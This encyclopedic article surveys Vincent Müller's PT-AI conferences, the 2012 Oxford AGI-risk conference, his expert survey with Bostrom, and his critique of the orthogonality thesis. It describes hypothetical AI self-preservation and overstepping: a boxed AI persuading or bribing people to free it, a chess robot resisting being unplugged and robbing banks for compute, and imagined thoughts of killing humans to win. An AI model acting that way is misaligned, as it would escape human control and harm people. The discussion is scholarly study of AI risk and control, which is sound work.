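# Vincent C. Müller, the PT-AI conferences and the risks of artificial general intelligence

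## Who is Vincent Müller, and how open to AGI risk were the conferences he founded?

Vincent C. Müller is a philosopher of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg in Germany. In 2011 he founded the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) conference series, which still meets, and in 2012 he co-organised an Oxford conference on what might go wrong if machines became as capable as people. He has long held that this danger deserves research. Since 2021 he has also argued that the standard argument for it, which concludes with human extinction, is unsound.

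Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad ability at roughly human level, rather than ability at one kind of task, such as playing chess. Superintelligence, as Müller defines it following the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) describes how AGI might lead to superintelligence. People build a machine at about their own level, that machine builds a better one, the better one builds one better still, and the growth may accelerate. The singularity is the supposed point after which AI improves itself beyond human control and prediction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction.

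In his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), Müller called the word "singularity" "pretty much discredited in academic circles" and on its way to becoming the trademark of an ideology. He had in mind the techno-optimism of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who Müller thought equated intelligence with computing power and ignored both the difficulties and the risks of AI. So his complaint was partly that people who talked of a singularity worried too little about those risks.

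### Career

According to his online CV, Müller studied philosophy with cognitive science, linguistics and history at Marburg, Hamburg, London and Oxford. He taught at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki from 1998 to 2019. From 2009 to 2014 he also coordinated EUCog, a European research network on artificial cognitive systems that the EU funded with several million euros. EUCog helped pay for the first PT-AI conference.

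Müller's most relevant appointment here is a James Martin Research Fellowship at Oxford, which ran from 2011 to 2015. It placed him in the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. Müller then held a fellowship at Leeds (2016–22) and a chair at Eindhoven (2019–22). In 2022 he won an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a German prize worth €3.5 million that comes with a permanent post. He now directs the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) at Erlangen, which has six postdoctoral and six doctoral researchers. When the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) gave him its senior award, the board cited his organising as well as his scholarship. IACAP's *2025 Covey Award Winner* mentions his "sustained role in leading and organizing the philosophical community".

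### Thessaloniki, 2011

Müller organised the first PT-AI conference, held at Anatolia College on 3 and 4 October 2011. PT-AI's *Program* (2011) lists 52 talks (three keynotes, ten invited lectures and 39 shorter section talks), and most are about whether thinking is computation, whether it needs a body, or whether a machine could be conscious. Müller and Bostrom later described the audience as mostly theory-minded people who did no technical work and were often critical of claims for easy progress in AI.

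Hubert Dreyfus, who had been attacking AI's promises since the mid-1960s, opened the meeting by criticizing what he called the first step fallacy, the belief that because a first step has succeeded, the remaining steps will follow straightforwardly. James Moor of Dartmouth College closed the meeting with a keynote on robot ethics and a matching "last step fallacy". Moor argued that it would be a mistake to put off robot ethics merely because nobody knows whether fully responsible artificial agents will ever exist.

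Four of the 52 talks dealt with the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom gave an invited lecture, "Superintelligence: The Control Problem". Stuart Armstrong, also from Oxford, examined the proposal to keep a powerful AI in a "box", cut off from the world and allowed only to answer questions. He thought that, on some not unreasonable assumptions, the boxed system would be barely safer than a free one, since it could persuade or bribe people to let it out. He sorted precautions into limits on what the system can do and know, attempts to give it the right motives, and checks meant to catch bad behaviour in time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the other two talks. In one he surveyed answers to the "singularity paradox", the worry that superintelligent machines might be too dumb to have common sense. In the other he called machine ethics the wrong approach and challenged researchers to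 build systems that could prove their own safety even while improving themselves.

Two weeks afterwards, in *Report for "The Reasoner"*, Müller (2011) saw a "move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity. He also thought that discussing ethics was becoming more urgent "whether or not AI is ultimately 'possible'", a view close to the one he later defended about risk.

The first of two publications that followed was a 2012 issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*, which Müller edited, with five of the invited papers. The first paper, Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", sets out his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The next, Dreyfus's "A History of First Step Fallacies", likens AI's early successes to the first monkey that climbed a tree, which was not progress towards the moon. In his preface, *Introduction*,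 Müller (2012) described machines surpassing human intelligence as a "now acceptable notion" with a central role in both papers. He leaned slightly towards Dreyfus, whom he credited with explaining why it was "a risky strategy" to ignore the basic problems of AI on the grounds that the systems keep getting better.

Müller also edited the second publication, a Springer book of the section talks. Of the 30 papers listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp (dblp's *1st PT-AI 2011*), three are about the dangers of AI: Armstrong's and both of Yampolskiy's, including the one on the singularity paradox.

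### Oxford, December 2012: AGI-Impacts

Fourteen months later, a whole conference was devoted to the subject. "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI-Impacts) took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. It was paired with AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of researchers who want to build general intelligence directly. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller and Anders Sandberg, all of Oxford, as organisers. According to Müller, he and Bostrom did the academic organising with help from the others, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side.

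The organisers asked in their call for papers how to predict the impact of superintelligent machines, and whether anyone could establish a rigorous study of "realistic AGI control methods". The Singularity Institute, an AI risk group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered an accompanying prize, announced in the LessWrong post *AGI impacts conference in Oxford in December*. The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Steve Omohundro, who had written on the dangerous drives of goal-seeking machines, gave keynotes. So many submissions were about risks that Müller later dropped "impacts" from the title of the resulting journal issue.

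The exact attendance is uncertain. Müller and Bostrom give 111 participants for the two conferences together, 7 of whom came only for AGI-Impacts. In his 2014 editorial, Müller put attendance at the main AGI meeting alone at about 150 and said the vast majority stayed for the risk conference. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because Müller and Bostrom needed an exact list of participants to send out a questionnaire. On either figure, most attendees were trying to build AGI. Müller thanked them for their openness and noted that they, not the Oxford group, had proposed linking the two conferences.

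He has since made large claims for the event, calling it the "first conference on risks of AI" in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2016) and, in 2026, the first conference on AI ethics.

The 2016 claim is hard to dispute if "conference" means an academic meeting with refereed papers and risk as its declared subject. The closest earlier candidate is the Winter Intelligence Conference, which the same hosts, the Future of Humanity Institute, held in January 2011, a date mentioned in the comments under the LessWrong post *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. Sandberg and Bostrom polled its participants on when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, so the conference certainly covered the future of AI, but it is less clear whether risk was its theme. The four risk talks at Thessaloniki were part of a general programme.

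The 2026 claim fails the same check. In 2005, seven years before AGI-Impacts, the main American association for AI research (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics, the question of how to make machines behave ethically. By 2011 the topic was familiar enough for Moor to give a keynote on robot ethics at Müller's own conference, and for Yampolskiy to complain there that machine ethics was fast becoming fashionable. The claim could be true only if "AI ethics" meant the ethics of AGI risk, and few readers would take it that way.

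### Oxford to Amsterdam, 2013–2025

PT-AI returned in September 2013, at St Antony's College, Oxford, again with Müller as sole organiser. The meeting's 21 announced themes included "super-intelligence". The keynote speakers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Luciano Floridi. Müller (2016) reports in *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* that he received 103 abstracts and accepted 34. The resulting book has 33 chapters. Russell's is the first after the introduction, and the last is Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts on when machines might match human professionals and what would follow.

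Russell's involvement is weaker evidence of interest in risk than it now looks. He is now widely known as one of the most prominent people warning about AI, but his 2013 lecture and his chapter were both about how to define rationality, and the newspaper article he signed with Stephen Hawking did not come out until May 2014. Judging by the titles in PT-AI's *Programme* for 2013, only Müller's own talk, which presented the survey, was plainly about the dangers of advanced AI. The closest others were Miles Brundage's talk on responsible innovation in AI and Robin Zebrowski's "The Machine Uprising Has Been Delayed (Again)", which drew on theories of the extended mind to challenge AI's prospects.

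The third meeting, at Leeds in November 2017, had more talks on AGI risk. PT-AI's *Programme* for that year includes Michael Prinzing on "friendly superintelligence", Tom Everitt on a vision for safe AI, and a team from Canberra on the off-switch game, a mathematical model of whether an AI would let people turn it off. Sander Beckers's "Argument Against Artificial Intelligence" is more loosely related. With Beckers's talk included, that makes four of the 28 section talks.

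Here are the three meetings side by side. A talk or paper counts as being about danger if its title or abstract (if it has one) concerns harm from AI at or above human level.

| Meeting | Talks | About danger | Papers published | About danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki 2011 | 52 | 4 | 35 | 4 |
| Oxford 2013 | 42 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| Leeds 2017 | 35 | 4 | 32 | 2 |

Titles are a rough guide, and counting Brundage and Zebrowski would raise the 2013 figure to three, but the share still never gets much above a tenth. Two of the four Leeds talks, Everitt's and the one on the off-switch game, are not in the proceedings, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017* (Müller 2018), although the book's abstract lists "AI threats to humanity and AI safety" among its subjects. In his editorial note, Müller saw "a significant increase in ethics" and felt that the field had entered the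 mainstream. The ethics chapters are about driverless cars, autonomous weapons, legal personhood and the moral status of machines, so most of that increase had nothing to do with superintelligence.

The next conference was held in Gothenburg in September 2021, half of it online. Müller organised it with two computer scientists, Ivica Crnkovic and Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, according to PT-AI's *Call for Papers*, and edited the proceedings, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2021*. PT-AI's *Conference Programme* lists ethics talks on topics including friendship between people and AI, AI-generated art and rights for robots. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers who published a reply to Müller's case against the existential risk argument that same year, chaired one ethics session. The 2023 conference was held in Erlangen, by then the home of Müller's university.

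Müller used to run the conference alone. By 2025 it had a new name, PhAI, and the backing of the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded and chairs. The Society held the sixth conference in Amsterdam on 23 and 24 October 2025. Its conference page, *6th Conference on "Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence" (PhAI 2025)*, lists Müller, Guido Löhr and Ian Robertson as the organisers. The three also chaired a programme committee of about forty. The papers go to *Philosophy of AI*, a journal that Müller co-edits.

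The call for papers for Amsterdam, in PhilEvents' *Biannual Conference on the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests eight topics, including authorship, consciousness, the future of work, bias, and AI's influence on what people believe, but not superintelligence or existential risk. The list is short and the organisers wanted it "broadly conceived", so nobody with a paper on AI risk had reason to stay away. In 2013, however, superintelligence was listed as a separate topic, even though far fewer people were worried about it then.

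### How much of this was Müller's doing?

Müller founded the PT-AI conference series and has organised it, alone or with others. He invited Bostrom and Dreyfus to the same meeting, published their papers one after the other, and edited volumes that included both people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the idea was confused. All this is on record, but the claim that his own views about risk motivated him is an inference, and there are other possible explanations.

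The most obvious explanation for the conferences' openness to AGI risk is Müller's fellowship at Oxford. He already held it when the Thessaloniki conference met, and an Oxford programme on future technology was among the sponsors. Oxford colleagues gave two of the four risk talks, and another worked with him on the 2013 survey. The job may well have brought him both the topic and the speakers, though he may equally have sought it because the topic already interested him. But the fellowship cannot explain the four risk talks at the 2017 Leeds conference, because Müller had left Oxford by then and the speakers came from Chapel Hill, Cornell and Canberra.

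Armstrong's talk and Yampolskiy's two in 2011 were section talks, as were all four of the Leeds ones, and section talks went through double-blind review. An organiser can influence that process through the call for papers and the choice of referees, but he does not hand-pick the results. He has a free hand in choosing invited speakers. Of the 28 keynotes and invited lectures across the three meetings, only Bostrom's was plainly about the dangers of advanced AI, though two of the Leeds keynotes came close: Susan Schneider's on AGI and consciousness, and Peter Millican's, which took in the future of humanity. The invitations therefore give little sign that Müller was using PT-AI to promote the subject. He did help to build a whole conference, AGI-Impacts, around risk, but with three Oxford colleagues and at the suggestion of the AGI researchers.

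The field was also changing. By 2016 Müller was writing of "an increasing focus on matters of risk and ethics" in a subject that had traditionally dealt with other things, and a conference that accepted any good work submitted would have included some papers on these topics under almost any organiser. Comparing the rejection rate for papers on risk with the rate for all other papers would settle the question, but Müller published only the totals.

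The programmes support the more modest claim that PT-AI included AGI risk early, before an audience inclined to doubt it. Papers on the subject were refereed, presented and published as book chapters in the ordinary academic way. This had some value for a topic that many academics in 2011 still regarded as science fiction, though it never became the main subject of the conferences.

The pattern is similar at PAIR, where Müller lists four doctoral fellowships. One, held since 2024 by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is for a thesis on "Instrumental Convergence and AI risk". The other three are on artificial consciousness, political AI ethics and human autonomy. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. It is one of the main reasons people give for expecting a superintelligence to be dangerous.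 Müller had called the argument for existential risk unsound three years before the fellowship began.

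## What did Müller's risks volume and expert survey say about AGI?

Müller turned the papers from AGI-Impacts, the 2012 Oxford conference, into a journal issue in 2014 and a book in 2016. In his editorials he argued that AGI risk deserved research even if disaster was unlikely. Over the same period he and Bostrom asked four groups of researchers, including the Oxford audience, when they expected machines to match human workers and whether the result would be good or bad.

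### From conference papers to a book

Nine of the thirteen papers and keynotes from AGI-Impacts were submitted as articles on time and passed Müller's further review, which included a check with plagiarism software. He published them in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI) as issue 26(3). According to Müller, readers downloaded papers from the issue about 20,000 times in its first year, and the publishers suggested expanding it into a book with some newer material. The resulting book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, adds two chapters, by Daniel Dewey and Mark Bishop.

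Most of those readers came for Steve Omohundro's paper. The journal's contents page for *Risks of general artificial intelligence* lists about 22,400 article views up to June 2015, and his paper had 17,559 of them, or 78%. Four of the other eight papers had fewer than 150 views each. Publicity probably explains much of the gap. Cision carried a press release about Omohundro's paper, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, and PsyPost ran a news item, *Autonomous machines*, that compared the paper's scenario to a *Terminator* film.

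Müller introduced the book as the first edited volume on the risks of AI. That claim is fair only if it means a volume entirely about risk, because he also cites an earlier collection, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which has a chapter on "friendly" AI.

### Four of the chapters

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, argued that autonomous systems are likely to behave harmfully unless people design them very carefully. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. A rational system, in his sense, picks whatever action best serves its utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy computing power, so it also has a reason for "breaking into computers and robbing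 banks". Both reasons follow from the chess goal, as long as the robot can think about the world beyond the board and act in it. Omohundro's remedy, the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", is to start with systems that people can prove to be safe and use them to develop later ones.

In *Bounding the Impact of Artificial General Intelligence*, András Kornai held that no physical lock or other safety mechanism could restrain an AGI, and he looked to ethics for a proof that it would behave morally. He relied on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim the freedom and well-being that acting requires, and to be consistent must grant the same to every other agent. Kornai concluded that a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine would come to see what is moral and act accordingly. Müller noted that this amounts to denying Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

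Kornai's guarantee holds only if someone can show formally that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. The argument must also lead the machine to act on its conclusion, and a system that follows every step might not do so unless reasoning alone can move it to act.

Dewey's chapter covers strategies for a fast takeoff, a move from human-level AI to superintelligence so quick that people have little time to react. Speed matters for the other proposals too. Omohundro's plan, for example, takes time because it goes from one safe system to the next.

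Bishop thought there was no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI. In his view, machines will never reach the necessary abilities because they will lack conscious experience, understanding and insight. He wanted people to worry about risks they know are coming, such as military uses of AI. His argument is weakest where it infers what machines cannot do from what they lack. Omohundro's robot needs to find effective means to its goal, and it is not obvious that it must be conscious to do so. Bishop would have to show that a machine without understanding also fails at such tasks.

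### Müller's own position

Müller wrote an editorial for the journal issue and expanded it for the book. He first claims that the human level of intelligence is not special, since we can easily imagine natural or artificial agents that are vastly superior to people. He adds that AI seems to be developing faster and faster, and that intelligent machines would speed it up further. If intelligence is a single quantity, this growth will take AI through the narrow human range to superintelligence. People might then lose control, which would be a significant and perhaps existential risk.

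The "if" matters because Müller later denies, in the same editorial, that intelligence is a simple property with one dimension. Without a single scale, AI might pass people at some abilities and stay behind at others, so there might be no particular moment when it overtakes them. AI could still be dangerous, but the argument from steady growth would be weaker.

In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller argues that the risk is worth researching even if the growth is unlikely. If a plane had a 3% chance of crashing, that would be reason enough not to board it. Likewise, he argues, even a 3% chance that AI will wipe out humanity is "entirely sufficient to motivate the research", because the stakes in ordinary research are usually much lower.

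This seems right as an argument for research, because studying the problem costs little compared with what it might prevent, and not knowing the probability is a reason to look into it. But the 3% is only an example, which Müller introduces with the word "say". Nobody can estimate the real figure from past cases, as safety investigators can for plane crashes, because there has never been a superintelligence. A reader who thinks the real chance is one in a billion can agree with everything Müller says about the plane and still see no reason to worry about AI. The comparison is also a little odd as a case for research, because the sensible response to a 3% risk of a crash is to get off the plane. Applied strictly, it would mean that people should stop building AGI, and Müller did not go that far.

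For evidence about likelihood, Müller turned to his survey with Bostrom. He wrote that technical experts thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely than not by 2050, and he described HLMI as surpassing human ability "in nearly all respects". But the experts had answered a question about a much less capable machine, one that could do most jobs as well as a typical person.

In the book, Müller added a discussion of a split he saw opening up. People on the "existential risks" side, such as Dewey, stressed the dangers to humanity, while people on the "normal ethics" side, such as Bishop, stressed the obstacles AI faced. Müller complained that Bostrom had dismissed consciousness and mental content in a footnote and had not mentioned embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body. But he accepted Bostrom's point that AI is not impossible merely because some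 people predicted it too early. He thought either side could be wrong, and wrote that "we need to talk." Superintelligence might never arrive, or it might be likely, and he thought that as long as both are possible, researchers should study the consequences and also take the arguments about limits seriously.

Müller also had doubts about the whole subject. Most proposals for controlling a superintelligence assume that it will be an agent with goals, rather like a person. Müller asked whether anything can have goals, as opposed to a mere utility function, if it cannot feel pleasure or pain. If having goals requires such feelings, he added in 2014, then people must also treat an agent with goals ethically. A superintelligence without goals might still be dangerous, but researchers would know almost nothing about it.

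This led him to ask whether rigorous work was possible yet. The AI of the day gave few clues to what a superintelligence would be like, and people might be unable to understand one far cleverer than themselves anyway. In 2014 he feared that such work would look like "theological speculation", but thought cautious progress "better than nothing". In the book he also feared "ideological fervour", and thought cautious progress better than "rushing headlong into the dark". He had become more worried about the quality of the debate and, it seems, about the danger of not having it.

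### The survey of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how widely experts shared the concern about superintelligence, which some people took very seriously and others regarded as science fiction. They sent an online questionnaire to four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in the 2011 Thessaloniki conference, more than a year after it took place.
- AGI: participants in the two joint Oxford conferences of December 2012, about ten days afterwards.
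- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which might have put some people off, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. They defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". They later admitted that "most" was unclear, since it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in.

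The first question was which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. It was included partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would require before they gave any dates. Cognitive science came top with 48%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the basis of today's systems, each got between 35% and 40%.

Respondents then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming science continued without major disruption. Next they estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. Finally they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

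In the table, the dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians. The last two columns are means, and "bad" includes "extremely bad".

| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Bad outcome | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
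| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

Few respondents expected the fast takeoff that Dewey wrote about. The median chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was only 10%.

The PT-AI group's answers are the most surprising, because its members were often sceptical about progress in AI and expected HLMI later than the AGI group did, yet thought a bad outcome almost as likely. Müller and Bostrom explain the difference in worry by dividing the groups into "theoretical" (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" (EETN and TOP100). This does not fit well with their remark that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. A simpler explanation is that the two worried groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom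 organised and that included talks about the dangers. The AGI group had heard a whole programme of such talks less than two weeks before the survey.

### How far to trust the figures

The combined results depend heavily on who replied. AGI conference-goers gave 72 of the 170 replies, and the combined median date for a 50% chance, 2040, is the same as theirs, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The AGI group also raised the combined figure for superintelligence within thirty years to 75%, which is higher than any other group's. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the date for a 50% chance more cautiously, as "around 2040-2050".

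The counting also has smaller problems. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once for each group, so fewer than 170 people replied. They also left "never" out of the averages. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date, so this barely affects it, but 28 did for the 90% date. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median 90% date moves from the middle of the dated answers to about three-fifths of the way through them, which is after 2075.

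Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. About 30 respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the first question, but only seven said that HLMI would never have a 50% chance of existing. Some of the others may have skipped the question about dates. Any who answered it gave a year for something they had said no method would help bring about.

The 31% came from a question about the long-run effect of HLMI. Someone who expected HLMI to stay at about the human level would have answered it without superintelligence in mind. Yet people often quote the figure as the chance that superintelligence will turn out badly, and Müller and Bostrom's summary is easy to read that way.

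Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time", and thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. People who think the whole idea confused are the least likely to fill in a form about it, so their opinion is missing from the results. To check for this problem, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three replied, and the other 25, the people most likely to agree with Dreyfus, did not. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group had, and the one from PT-AI expected it later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

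An older poll suggests how much the results can depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, which is much harder than doing most professions. Of 123 answers, 41% were "never" and another 41% were "more than 50 years".

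Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions. Müller's journal issue includes a paper in which Stuart Armstrong and two co-authors test five famous predictions about AI and find them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Müller and Bostrom also made a more modest argument that doesn't use the survey data. They knew of no compelling reason why progress in AI would stop or why superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so they thought people had better investigate. Like the plane analogy, this argument supports research without settling how large the risk is.

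### Later surveys

The survey appeared on a preprint server in August 2025, but its answers date from 2012 and 2013. They are now mainly of interest as a record of what these groups believed before the current wave of AI.

In a much larger survey a decade later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 these researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Three of Müller and Bostrom's groups had given similar dates, but for machines that could do most professions at a typical level, whereas HLMI now meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, although the two seem nearly equivalent.

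Grace and colleagues also found that the form of the question affected the forecasts. Respondents who gave a year for each probability, as in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom used only the first form, so their dates may be earlier than another questionnaire would have produced.

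Respondents to the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a mean probability of 9% and a median of 5%. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean for existential catastrophe was 18% overall but 8% in the TOP100 group. The 2023 respondents' median chance of vastly superhuman AI within thirty years of HLMI was 60%, which is also closer to the figures for Müller and Bostrom's other groups than to the AGI group's 90%. These comparisons support the suspicion that the AGI conference-goers were unusual, and that the combined figures from 2012–13 overstated how worried AI researchers in general were.

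Dreyfus's complaint also has a later parallel in Scientific American, where *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the newer survey framed its questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues had tried several wordings, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. This is some evidence against the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it doesn't answer the objection that such questions shouldn't be asked at all.

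The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter standard for AGI than Müller and Bostrom did. It requires a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be somewhat later.

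Other groups expect it much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster from the previous year's survey expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* likens these forecasters to junior AI professionals of a kind common in AI safety, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Like the Oxford audience in 2012, they gave early dates and were very worried. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported experts saying that superintelligence itself might come as soon as 2027.

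Recent experience favours the earlier dates, at least over the short run. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too, so the panel's date of 2050 may well be too late.

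## Does Müller think the argument for existential risk from AI is sound?

Müller does not think the argument is sound, though he does not conclude that AI is safe. He made his case with Michael Cannon, whom he supervised at Eindhoven, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which the philosophy journal *Ratio* published online in July 2021 and in print the following year. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual argument rests on two premises, each true on a charitable reading, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the word "intelligence" has a different meaning in each.

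### The argument and its alleged flaw

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument like this:

- Premise 1, the singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis: an agent could have any goals, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

The second premise comes from Bostrom's 2012 paper in the PT-AI journal issue. The paper describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. The argument needs a premise of this kind because a superintelligence that was bound to be good would presumably not wipe anyone out.

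An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Müller and Cannon attack the validity. In premise 1, they say, superintelligence is what people have, only much more of it. They call this general intelligence, and they think it includes the ability to widen a problem and reflect on one's goals. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They trace this notion to decision theory, in which a rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

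EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is the value the agent puts on that outcome. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and thinks of more actions, but U does not change. On this notion of intelligence, it is hardly surprising that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

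Bostrom's definition of intelligence supports this diagnosis. The LessWrong post *The domain of orthogonality* reports that he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He adds that his thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that would motivate every fully rational agent, because an agent might be excellent at means-ends reasoning without being fully rational. This is a fair defence of the thesis, but anyone who uses it must use the same narrow notion of intelligence in premise 1.

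Replying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part. The rest of the agent's intelligence might still affect its goals.

### If both premises mean general intelligence

People reflect on their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see this as pointless. Müller and Cannon expect an intellect far beyond ours to be able to do the same. They say a defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to hold that such an agent could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They reply that people sometimes do reflect, revise and act, so the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments".

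But "sometimes" is not enough to refute Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what is possible. A single brilliant fanatic who never wavers would show that high intelligence can go with a terrible goal. When Cannon posted the paper on LessWrong, one reader made much the same point by listing people who had general intelligence in the relevant sense but stuck to very different goals for years, among them Hitler and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

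### If both premises mean instrumental intelligence

The game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero already have superhuman instrumental ability at their games and threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like. Müller and Cannon think such a system would have to move to a wider "frame", meaning a wider view of what is relevant, to become Omohundro's chess robot, which seeks more computing power and resists being unplugged. People do this easily. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

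Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and may think hard about staying alive, but what counts as the problem hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that threatened humanity would need the general's kind of intelligence, and Müller and Cannon ask why such a machine could not question its goals.

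The comparison helps them less than it seems to, because a general who gives up a battle to win the war has dropped a lesser goal for a greater one without asking whether the war is worth winning. Defenders of orthogonality expect a superintelligence to behave the same way, changing its means freely while keeping its final goal fixed.

Müller and Cannon's main illustration is "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and massively improved AlphaGo. They list fourteen thoughts and say that the standard argument needs four of them to be accessible to the system and the other ten not. Here are the four, in shortened form, beside four of the ten:

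| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I cannot win if I am turned off | Some things are more important than my winning |
| Dominating the world improves my chances | World domination may involve suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans improves my chances | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |

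Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a system could recognise that an off switch matters to its game but could not recognise that the game itself might not matter very much.

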